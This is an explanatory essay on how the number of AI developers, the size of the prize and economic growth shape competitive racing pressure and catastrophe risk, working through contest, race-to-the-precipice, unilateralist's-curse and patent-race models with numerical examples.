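# How economic and population size affect competitive pressure among AI developers

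## What competitive pressure is and which kinds of size could change it

Competitive pressure among AI developers is the extra speed or risk that a developer accepts because rivals may get ahead. A developer here means a firm or state programme that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Developers are usually racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A developer with no rivals might still hurry to earn revenue or cure diseases, so speed alone does not prove competitive pressure.

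In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they turned to a government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. According to the statement, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

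Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares competition among AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better if both held back, but each does better by pressing on regardless of what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same payoffs but rejects them because racers may overestimate what they stand to win and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

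In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race for strategic or economic advantage that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, averaged 3.49 on a five-point severity scale, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate was a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. These figures are averages of opinion, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

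### Why being first can pay and care can cost time

The prize is how much more money, power or security a developer gets by winning the race than by losing it. For a firm, it may be commercial leadership. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a share sale, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company has told investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not manage this. A lead in this work can grow, because a stronger model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

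For a state, the prize may depend mostly on enmity, which is how bad a developer thinks it would be for a rival to succeed, ranging from indifference to as bad as a disaster. A government with the highest enmity has a large prize to win even if it expects little direct benefit from AGI, because winning stops its rival from winning.

The first company to arrive does not always win, for instance because customers can switch to a later model. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies it in a model of three AI companies, where each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. In the paper's illustrative calibration, a company that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three arrive together.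 *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead to premature deployment, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free.

Care slows a developer down partly because it uses resources that could have sped up its work. AI research runs on computing power, or compute, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". The paper's reference developer puts 50 percent of its compute into research on more capable models, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. More compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from research on more capable models, and taking it from that research slows progress.

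In Gan's model, a developer that cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 50 to 25 percent takes about 22 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The delay is modest because compute keeps growing, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

Care can also mean waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that could deploy AGI. The longer they spend on safety research before deploying it, the more likely it is to behave as intended, and with no such research time, failure is almost certain. But while one state waits, the other could deploy first.

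### Who bears the danger

The losers of an ordinary commercial race lose their investment, but a catastrophe from AGI would harm everyone, including the winner's rivals. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company destroys every company's stake. Suppose three companies each have a stake worth 100, and one can speed up, which would add a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it does, the three together lose 30 on average. The company that speeds up bears 10 and keeps all the advantage of arriving sooner. The remaining 20 is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. If the companies jointly chose a common rule,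 meaning a speed limit that binds every developer, they would take the full 30 into account, but not losses to the public, which Gan does not count.

Wioletta Dziuda, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's policy school, why a firm might race towards an AGI that it expects to do more harm than good. She said the firm would suffer the catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

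### Four kinds of size

A "bigger" race can mean one with more developers, a larger prize, more resources for each developer, or a larger economy and population behind them. These often change together, but they don't have to. For example, a merger reduces the number of developers but can leave their combined compute unchanged, and a profitable new use for AI raises the prize without increasing developers' compute.

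"More developers" can mean two things. One is fragmentation, where an industry is divided among more developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this with a fixed pool of resources, so each extra firm leaves less for the others. Gan instead adds companies that bring their own compute, so the whole industry grows with each arrival. A result for one case may not hold for the other.

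Economic and population size affect competitive pressure through the other quantities. A larger economy has more customers, which can raise the prize, and more savings, which can buy existing developers more compute or fund new developers. A larger population can supply more buyers and researchers, and its age structure can affect how many there are of each. These routes can lead to different results, so anyone who claims that a bigger economy makes the race worse has to say which route they mean.

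### Speed, conditional risk and total risk

The results also need separating. Speed is how soon AGI arrives. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI is reached. Total risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at all within some period. If the danger comes only with AGI, then

total risk = probability that AGI arrives in the period × conditional risk.

A single change can bring AGI sooner and lower the conditional risk, yet raise the total risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of AGI within ten years is 50 percent and the conditional risk is 20 percent, which makes the total risk 10 percent. Every developer then receives more compute and spends some of it on safety. The chance of AGI within ten years rises to 80 percent and the conditional risk falls to 15 percent, so the total risk rises to 12 percent. Over a period so long that AGI arrives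 either way, total and conditional risk are equal, so the choice of period can determine whether a change looks good or bad.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on conditional risk changes sign at a critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and conditional risk.

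Slower development is not always safer either. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate of catastrophe per month. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Part of the hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Another part comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and this risk accumulates every month. A slower developer has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the danger only if developers learn enough from safety research in the added months to outweigh the longer exposure.

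The number of developers also matters because each one can cause a catastrophe. If three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing one, the combined chance is 5.9 percent. With five developers, each more careful and with a 1.5 percent chance, the combined chance is 7.3 percent. Gan similarly finds that when each added company brings its own hazard, the total risk can rise even as every company spends a smaller share of its compute on research.

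### The simplest contest, worked through

Economists model rivalry for a prize as a contest, in which each party's chance of winning depends on its effort or strength relative to its rivals. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the field. The standard version, from Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle. Each unit of spending buys one ticket, one ticket wins, and nobody gets their money back.

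Call the prize R and the number of equal rivals n. One rival spends x, and all the others together spend Y. That rival wins with probability x/(x + Y), so its expected gain is

R × x/(x + Y) − x.

The rival raises x until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize:

R × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Equal rivals end up spending the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these into the condition gives

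x = R(n − 1)/n² for each rival, and R(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. With R = 100 and two rivals, each spends 25, wins half the time, and nets 25 on average. If one rival alone cuts its spending to 16 or raises it to 36, its average net falls to 23.

| Equal rivals (R = 100) | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets on average |
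|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of contenders grows, each spends less, because a raffle ticket is less likely to win when there are more tickets, but total spending rises. Doubling the prize to 200 doubles every amount in the table. A lone contender would spend nothing, so all the spending in this model is competitive pressure. Adding the first rival produces half of the spending that any number of rivals could produce.

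More rivals delay AGI if its arrival depends on how hard the single leading developer works. If discoveries spread between developers, or if many separate attempts make an early success more likely, the developers' total effort is the better guide, and more rivals bring AGI sooner.

The two rivals in the first row would each net 40 if they both spent 10 instead of 25. But then either one could raise its spending to about 22 and net about 47, leaving the other with about 22. The temptation to spend more shrinks when effort has less effect on who wins. In Corchón's general formula, an exponent on effort sets how decisive effort is, and halving it from 1 to one half halves what everyone spends. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which players spent more than the equilibrium predicts, so the table is a better guide to whether spending rises or falls than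 to how much people spend.

So far the number of rivals and the prize have been independent, but in practice a larger prize can attract more rivals. Corchón considers people who can enter the contest or earn a safe return elsewhere, and who keep entering until both pay the same. In the raffle each contender nets R/n², so with a prize of 100 and a safe return of 4, five enter. If the prize rises to 400, ten enter. Each then spends 36 instead of 16, and total spending rises from 80 to 360, more than the fourfold rise in the prize. But if general economic growth also quadruples the safe return, the number of contenders stays at five. Growth specific to AI can therefore affect the number of contenders differently from growth of the whole economy.

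The raffle leaves out much of what makes an AI race dangerous. A loser forfeits only its own spending, so there is no shared danger and no hazard externality. Contenders choose how much to spend, but not how to divide it between speed and safety. They also choose only once, all at the same time, whereas in a real race leads change and rivals react. Older models of patent races include changing leads but no shared disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both. Two firms can change speed at any moment, and a disaster ends the profits of both. The firms race when the danger is low, but racing at full speed all the time is no longer an equilibrium once the danger is high enough.

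Researchers who include these features reach different conclusions. Some hold that every added developer makes the race more dangerous. Others hold that two rivals are enough to make it dangerous and that adding more can reduce recklessness, and still others that the prize and the market behind it matter most. Researchers also disagree about whether economic growth leaves less time for safety or makes the world rich enough to take more care. The size and age of the population could have either effect.

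## The view that more developers make the race more dangerous

Three separate arguments support this view. The first is that having more rivals gives a developer an incentive to take less care. The second is that each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. The third is that the more developers can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly judge it safe to go ahead. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

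### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the incentive argument that later researchers have extended. In the model, several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins.

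After that, only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a developer that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference in capability between the weakest and the strongest possible developer. At µ = 4, it gains only a quarter of that difference.

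Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n developers then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it gains and loses as follows:

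- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ.
- If it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. It was going to win with probability 1/n anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n.

At the Nash equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en) when µ is below en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 percent for two developers and 80 percent for five.

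The number of developers affects only the expected loss from cutting safety. A small cut raises a developer's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger harms the developer only if it wins, which happens one time in five when there are five developers. In the raffle, by contrast, contenders pay for their tickets whether they win or lose.

The developers themselves would prefer more safety. If two of them took full precautions at µ = 1 and e = 1, each would expect a payoff of 0.5. But either could cut its safety to 0.9, win about 60 percent of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.54. At equilibrium, both cut their safety to 0.5, and each expects a payoff of only 0.25.

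The formula multiplies enmity by the number of developers, so halving enmity offsets doubling the number of developers. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two developers take full precautions, but five run a 60 percent risk.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this to study a pledge by every developer to donate part of its winnings. The pledge makes losing the race less bad for a developer, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose five developers with e = 1 and µ = 1 pledge 80 percent of the prize. If they value the donations as much as their own success, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the risk falls from 80 percent to zero. If they value the donations half as much, the risk falls only to 40 percent.

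### What developers know about each other

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable developer wins, but it can afford only as much care as its lead allows. Call its safety s and its lead over the runner-up Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. By staying behind, it expects (1 − e)s. It stays behind if

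s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if its lead is at least e. The average lead among n developers is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows because the top two tend to be closer together in a larger field. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third for two developers, which gives a 67 percent risk of disaster, and one sixth for five developers, which gives an 83 percent risk.

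Both figures are higher than when the developers have no information about capabilities. Two uninformed developers choose a safety level of 0.5 regardless of their actual capabilities. An informed leader chooses a level that high only if it leads by at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In the rest, it chooses a lower level because it knows its rival is close. At these values, telling two developers each other's capability adds as much risk as adding a third uninformed developer.

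A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that real developers don't choose a safety level once and keep it. A developer that learns it is close to building something dangerous may start spending much more on safety. This is a good reason to doubt that learning about their own progress makes developers more reckless. It is a weaker objection to the finding about rivals, since a developer that sees a rival close behind still has a reason to hurry.

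### When more developers lower the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in the case where each developer knows only its own capability. A strong developer expects to win, so it bears most of the danger it adds and takes more care. A weak one has little to lose and cuts more. At the equilibrium, a developer with capability c chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The most capable developer still wins. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

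| What each developer knows | Two developers, µ = 1, e = 1 | Five developers, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two developers, µ = 4, e = 0.5 | Five developers, µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

When capability matters a lot and each developer knows only its own, five developers are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak developers take risks, and that the most capable developer in a large group is unlikely to be weak.

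At µ = 4, with two developers, only those with a capability below 1.5 cut their safety. With five, the pressure is greater and everyone below 3 does. The winner is therefore more likely to have cut its safety with five developers (24 percent) than with two (14 percent). But with five, a winner that has cut its safety is usually close to the cut-off and has made only a small cut, so the average chance of disaster in these cases is one in six, compared with one in three with two developers. At µ = 10, the best of five almost never falls below 3, so the winner almost never cuts its safety.

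The exception is narrow. At e = 0.5, five developers are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5 percent. At e = 1, the threshold is about 7.3, where the risk is 2.5 percent. The exception also depends on secrecy. If developers can see each other's capability, going from two to five at µ = 4 and e = 0.5 more than doubles the risk. Companies that release models for anyone to test are probably closer to this case, except for any capabilities they keep private.

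These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry and the model gives every developer the same enmity towards every other. The model also has no dates and assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so its results describe the risk once AI is built, not how soon someone builds it. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), makes its advice conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

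Some later models also support this view, including one in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's calibrated model, adding companies can make each one race harder.

But a race can be dangerous even with few developers. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers that copy whichever behaviour brings the most benefit. They assumed that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and that the prize is easy to reach. Under these assumptions, all developers would do better by working safely if unsafe work had more than a 33 percent chance of ending in a setback, but they are more likely to choose unsafe work until that chance exceeds 78 percent. The main results hold for two developers as well as for several.

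### More developers, more chances of disaster

The argument from chance holds even if no developer cuts corners. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of n developers does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14 percent for three developers and 40 percent for ten. For ten developers to be no more dangerous than three, each of the ten would have to lower its risk from 5 percent to about 1.5 percent.

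The total risk depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. If all developers use similar methods, they may all succeed or all fail. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that current safety methods have a deep flaw. If there is a flaw, each developer has a 50 percent chance of disaster, and if there isn't, no developer has any. Each developer's risk is still 5 percent, but the total can't exceed 10 percent, however many developers there are.

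| Developers | Independent risks | Possible shared flaw | All fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 8.8% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.0% | 5% |

Today's models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

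Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's behaviour that was a direct response to mispricing and compared the rest between pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the test could easily have missed a small provider effect.

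These experiments tested exam questions and trades, which are very different from disasters. A disaster might also depend on a developer's haste, security or management, which the experiments didn't measure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives a more direct reason to expect shared failures. It points out that theoretical causes of misalignment, such as badly specified rewards, are not specific to one developer's way of training. Severe misalignment in one company's model is therefore evidence about other companies' models. If each developer's risk is 5 percent, the figures of 14 and 40 percent are probably too high, because they assume that the risks are independent.

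Shared flaws could also mean that 5 percent is too low. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider a developer that relies on ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, where any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. All ten fail in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also compare seven techniques and tentatively conclude that many have the same weaknesses. Similarity between a developer's safeguards therefore raises that developer's own risk, even though similarity between developers lowers the total risk for a given risk per developer.

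The argument also assumes that every developer eventually builds an AI that could cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause one, so four losing developers add no risk of their own. This would be realistic if the first developer to succeed could use its AI to prevent later disasters, or could give its rivals a working safety method. But if dangerous AI is easier to attack with than to defend against, one safe system may not protect anyone from the next developer's mistake. An extra developer could therefore add almost its full 5 percent to the total risk, or almost nothing.

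### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may also disagree about whether a step is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. They assume that all members want the common good and that the step has the same true value whoever takes it. Each member estimates that value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, and each member has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that somebody takes it is

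1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for a group of N members.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One member alone would act wrongly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50 percent with four members and 82 percent with ten. Even if the members' average estimate is accurate, the outcome depends on the most optimistic member.

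Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The paper's examples don't include AI, but one developer could similarly decide to train or release a model that others consider too dangerous.

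The formula is the same as for independent disasters, but here p is the chance of a mistaken decision. The curse also doesn't depend on rivalry, so lowering enmity or shrinking the prize would not remove it. Developers may also already be more optimistic than other informed people. Bostrom and colleagues note that some parties are unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped working towards it. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company to build it.

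As a remedy, they propose a "principle of conformity", under which members should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group is no longer expected to act too often. They describe several ways to do this.

Members can share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. But sharing takes time, the information may itself be dangerous, and well-informed people often still disagree. AI developers would also have to reveal commercial secrets to their rivals.

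A member can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It assumes that it is the most optimistic member and that all the others have decided against the step, then estimates what the step would be worth in that case. Bidders in an auction do something similar when they bid less than their own estimate, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated. In one example, where both the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a member of a group of two should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if its estimate is above 1. The correction works best if every member makes it, and it takes more careful reasoning than most people manage.

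The remaining option is to defer to the group while still disagreeing with it. Members can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. National laws help less when several countries can take the step, since the most optimistic country may allow it.

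Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. The objection is weaker when a step could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because later successes could not make up for it.

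The curse works in reverse when a joint project needs everyone to take part, because the member most pessimistic about the project can spoil it. A pause in AI development that needs every developer to agree is therefore harder to arrange with ten developers than with three, even if all ten mean well.

### Would merging developers help?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to merge. They say splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new developers somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

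Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical of this view. A single project would have no western rivals to race, though teams inside it might still compete. But rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and so much power in one place could make a coup easier. Thieves would have fewer security systems to target, but a single project might draw more serious attempts. Forethought's tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

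A merger of all Western developers would still leave China as a rival. Going from five developers to two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 percent in Armstrong and colleagues' model with no information, µ = 1 and e = 1. Removing the last rival would lower it to zero, since a lone developer has no competitor.

Pooling Western compute could also lengthen the lead over China. In the version of the model where everyone knows everyone's capability, with e = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40 percent risk of disaster, compared with 80 percent for a lead of 0.2. But Forethought warns that China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own development, which could shrink the lead again.

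## The view that two rivals are enough and that more can reduce recklessness

In every model so far, competitive pressure starts when a lone developer gets its first rival. The effect of a third or fourth developer is less clear. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that if developers value survival more than winning, the danger is greatest with two developers and recklessness falls as more join.

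### How the least careful player sets the risk for everyone

In Polborn's model, each of N players develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses a level of freedom, x, to give it. For an AI developer, x could be how much its AI may do without human approval. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but freedom beyond some unknown critical level causes a catastrophe.

The critical level is the same for all players, so the risk depends only on the highest x that anyone chooses. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the critical level is below 60. If one player chooses 60, everyone faces a 20 percent risk, including players that chose 30.

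If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for the prize in a contest that works like the raffle, except that a player at level x holds x^α tickets, where α is decisiveness. A player at level 60 beats a player at level 50 about 55 percent of the time when α is 1, and 86 percent when α is 10.

Every player gets a payoff of −1 from a catastrophe, 0 from losing the contest, and π from winning it. A player with π = 0.1 would accept at most one extra percentage point of risk of catastrophe for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning. Polborn illustrates π with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity, a view that implies π is zero.

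All players end up at the same x. The least careful player sets the risk for everyone, so a player below the highest x can raise its own to match and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk.

The player that values winning most sets the shared level of recklessness, since it has the most to gain from going further. If it prefers to stay where it is, so does everyone else, and if it goes further, the others follow. A group in which four players have π = 0.01 and one has π = 0.5 is therefore as reckless as one in which all five have π = 0.5. Persuading the four to care even less about winning would not make the group less reckless.

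High decisiveness makes players reckless even when the prize is small. When α is large, a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, so each player is tempted to go slightly further than the rest. In Polborn's example where the risk rises in proportion to x, with two players and π = 0.1, the risk of catastrophe is 7 percent at α = 3 and 42 percent at α = 30. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a separate model of states racing for a dangerous military technology and also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

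### Why the number of players can matter less than the prize

Suppose all N players are at the same level and one of them considers raising its x by 1 percent. If there is no catastrophe, its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each point is worth π. Against this, everyone's chance of survival falls by ε percent. If survival falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, for example, ε is 2. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 + π/N, which is its survival plus the prize it expects on average. It stays where it is only if the gain is no larger than the loss:

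α(N − 1)π/N² ≤ ε(1 + π/N), or α(N − 1)π/(N(N + π)) ≤ ε.

The left side of the second version measures competitive pressure. When it rises, the players settle at a more dangerous level. The following values are calculations from Polborn's condition with α = 1:

| Players | π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.54 |
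| 5 | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 0.071 | 0.42 |

Adding players makes a small advantage less likely to decide who wins, which lowers the pressure. But it also shrinks each player's expected prize, so each has less to lose in a catastrophe, which raises the pressure. When π is 0.1, almost all of what a player would lose is survival, which doesn't shrink as players are added, so the pressure falls from the start. When π is 10, going from two players to four cuts the gain from extra freedom by a quarter but cuts the loss by more, from 6 to 3.5, so the pressure rises.

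The pressure returns to its two-player level when there are 2 + π players. With π = 10, any number from three to eleven creates more pressure than two. Two players create the most pressure only when π is below 1, that is, when the prize is worth less than survival. When π is exactly 1, two and three players create equal pressure.

Polborn considers this a mild assumption. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that gamble. But π compares winning with losing, so it also depends on how bad losing is. On Armstrong and colleagues' enmity scale, π equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so π exceeds 1 when enmity exceeds 0.5. A government with an enmity of 0.9 has a π of 9, even if it values its own citizens' survival as much as anyone does.

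A firm that cares only about profit may also have a high π, because it would lose only its profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two such firms. Each keeps advancing its technology until it chooses to stop, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain from going further alone. Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to more than two firms.

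In one example, firms share a market according to how advanced they are. With two firms, the ceiling, or latest stopping time, comes when the risk per unit of time equals β + γ/2, where β is how fast the market grows with a firm's own technology and γ is how strongly a lead raises its share. With N firms and the same sharing rule, γ/2 becomes γ(N − 1)/N. Using the example's illustrative values, two firms stop after 3.5 units of time at the latest, while five could continue until 4.3. The ceiling comes later with more firms because each has a smaller share of the market to lose.

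### What adding a player could change

Polborn holds the highest π fixed as players join, but a new developer might be more reckless than the existing ones. With α = 1 and two players at π = 0.1, the pressure is 0.024. Adding a third player with π = 0.1 lowers it to 0.022, but adding one with π = 0.5 raises it to 0.095. If developers' values vary widely, a larger group is more likely to include someone who cares a great deal about winning, just as it is more likely to include an extreme optimist in the unilateralist's curse.

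Another limit is that all players share one critical level, so extra players add no separate chance of disaster. In the proportional case with π = 0.1 and α = 1, the risk is 2.3 percent for two players and 1.5 percent for five. If each player instead carried that risk independently, and no player changed its behaviour, the combined risk would be 4.6 percent for two players and 7.5 percent for five.

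The benefit of extra players is also smaller in highly decisive contests than Polborn's formula suggests, because the formula ensures only that no player would gain from a small increase in x, not from a large one. At α = 30 and π = 0.1, it gives a risk of 42 percent for two players and 21 percent for ten. But one of the ten could then raise its x by a tenth, which would increase its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent and the risk to only 23 percent. Under the full equilibrium condition in the same paper, the lowest risk that ten players can sustain is about 34 percent, which is still below the 42 percent for two players but much closer to it.

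Polborn also compares only the safest equilibrium for each number of players. Everyone being fully reckless is always an equilibrium too, because a player gains nothing from caution if another takes the maximum risk. Polborn points out that players who move one after another can avoid this outcome, but developers that choose at the same time have no such guarantee.

More freedom carries no direct penalty in this model. If it did, Polborn expects that high decisiveness might no longer lead to complete recklessness, but that the other main results would stay much the same. A different set-up can reverse the effect of extra players. In a paper Polborn co-wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and fragmentation raises the conditional risk.

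### What older models of patent races found

Economists had a similar disagreement about ordinary research decades earlier. Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979) models identical firms racing to make the same discovery, with the whole prize going to the first. Each firm invests once, at the start, and a larger investment gives it a higher chance of success at every moment. As more firms join, each one invests less, but the first success comes sooner because more firms are trying.

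Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed instead that firms keep paying costs until one of them wins. Under this assumption, each firm invests more as rivals join.

In Loury's race, a firm that loses has already paid its full bill, so more rivals make every unit of spending a worse bet. In Lee and Wilde's race, a rival's success also ends the firm's spending. A firm that succeeds gains the prize V but gives up its place in the unfinished race, which has some value W. If h′ is the extra chance of success that another unit of spending buys, the firm spends until

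h′ × (V − W) = 1.

With few rivals, W is high because the firm will probably have more chances to win, so it can take its time. More rivals lower W, which gives the firm more reason to finish immediately. This resembles Polborn's case with a large prize, where players who expect less from the future take more risk.

The table applies both models to firms whose chance of success rises with the square root of their spending and who don't mind waiting for the prize. All values are scaled so that a race between two firms equals 100.

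| Firms | Spending per firm, paid once | Average wait for a success | Spending per firm, paid until someone wins | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 89 | 71 | 144 | 56 |
| 5 | 64 | 50 | 178 | 30 |
| 10 | 36 | 33 | 202 | 14 |

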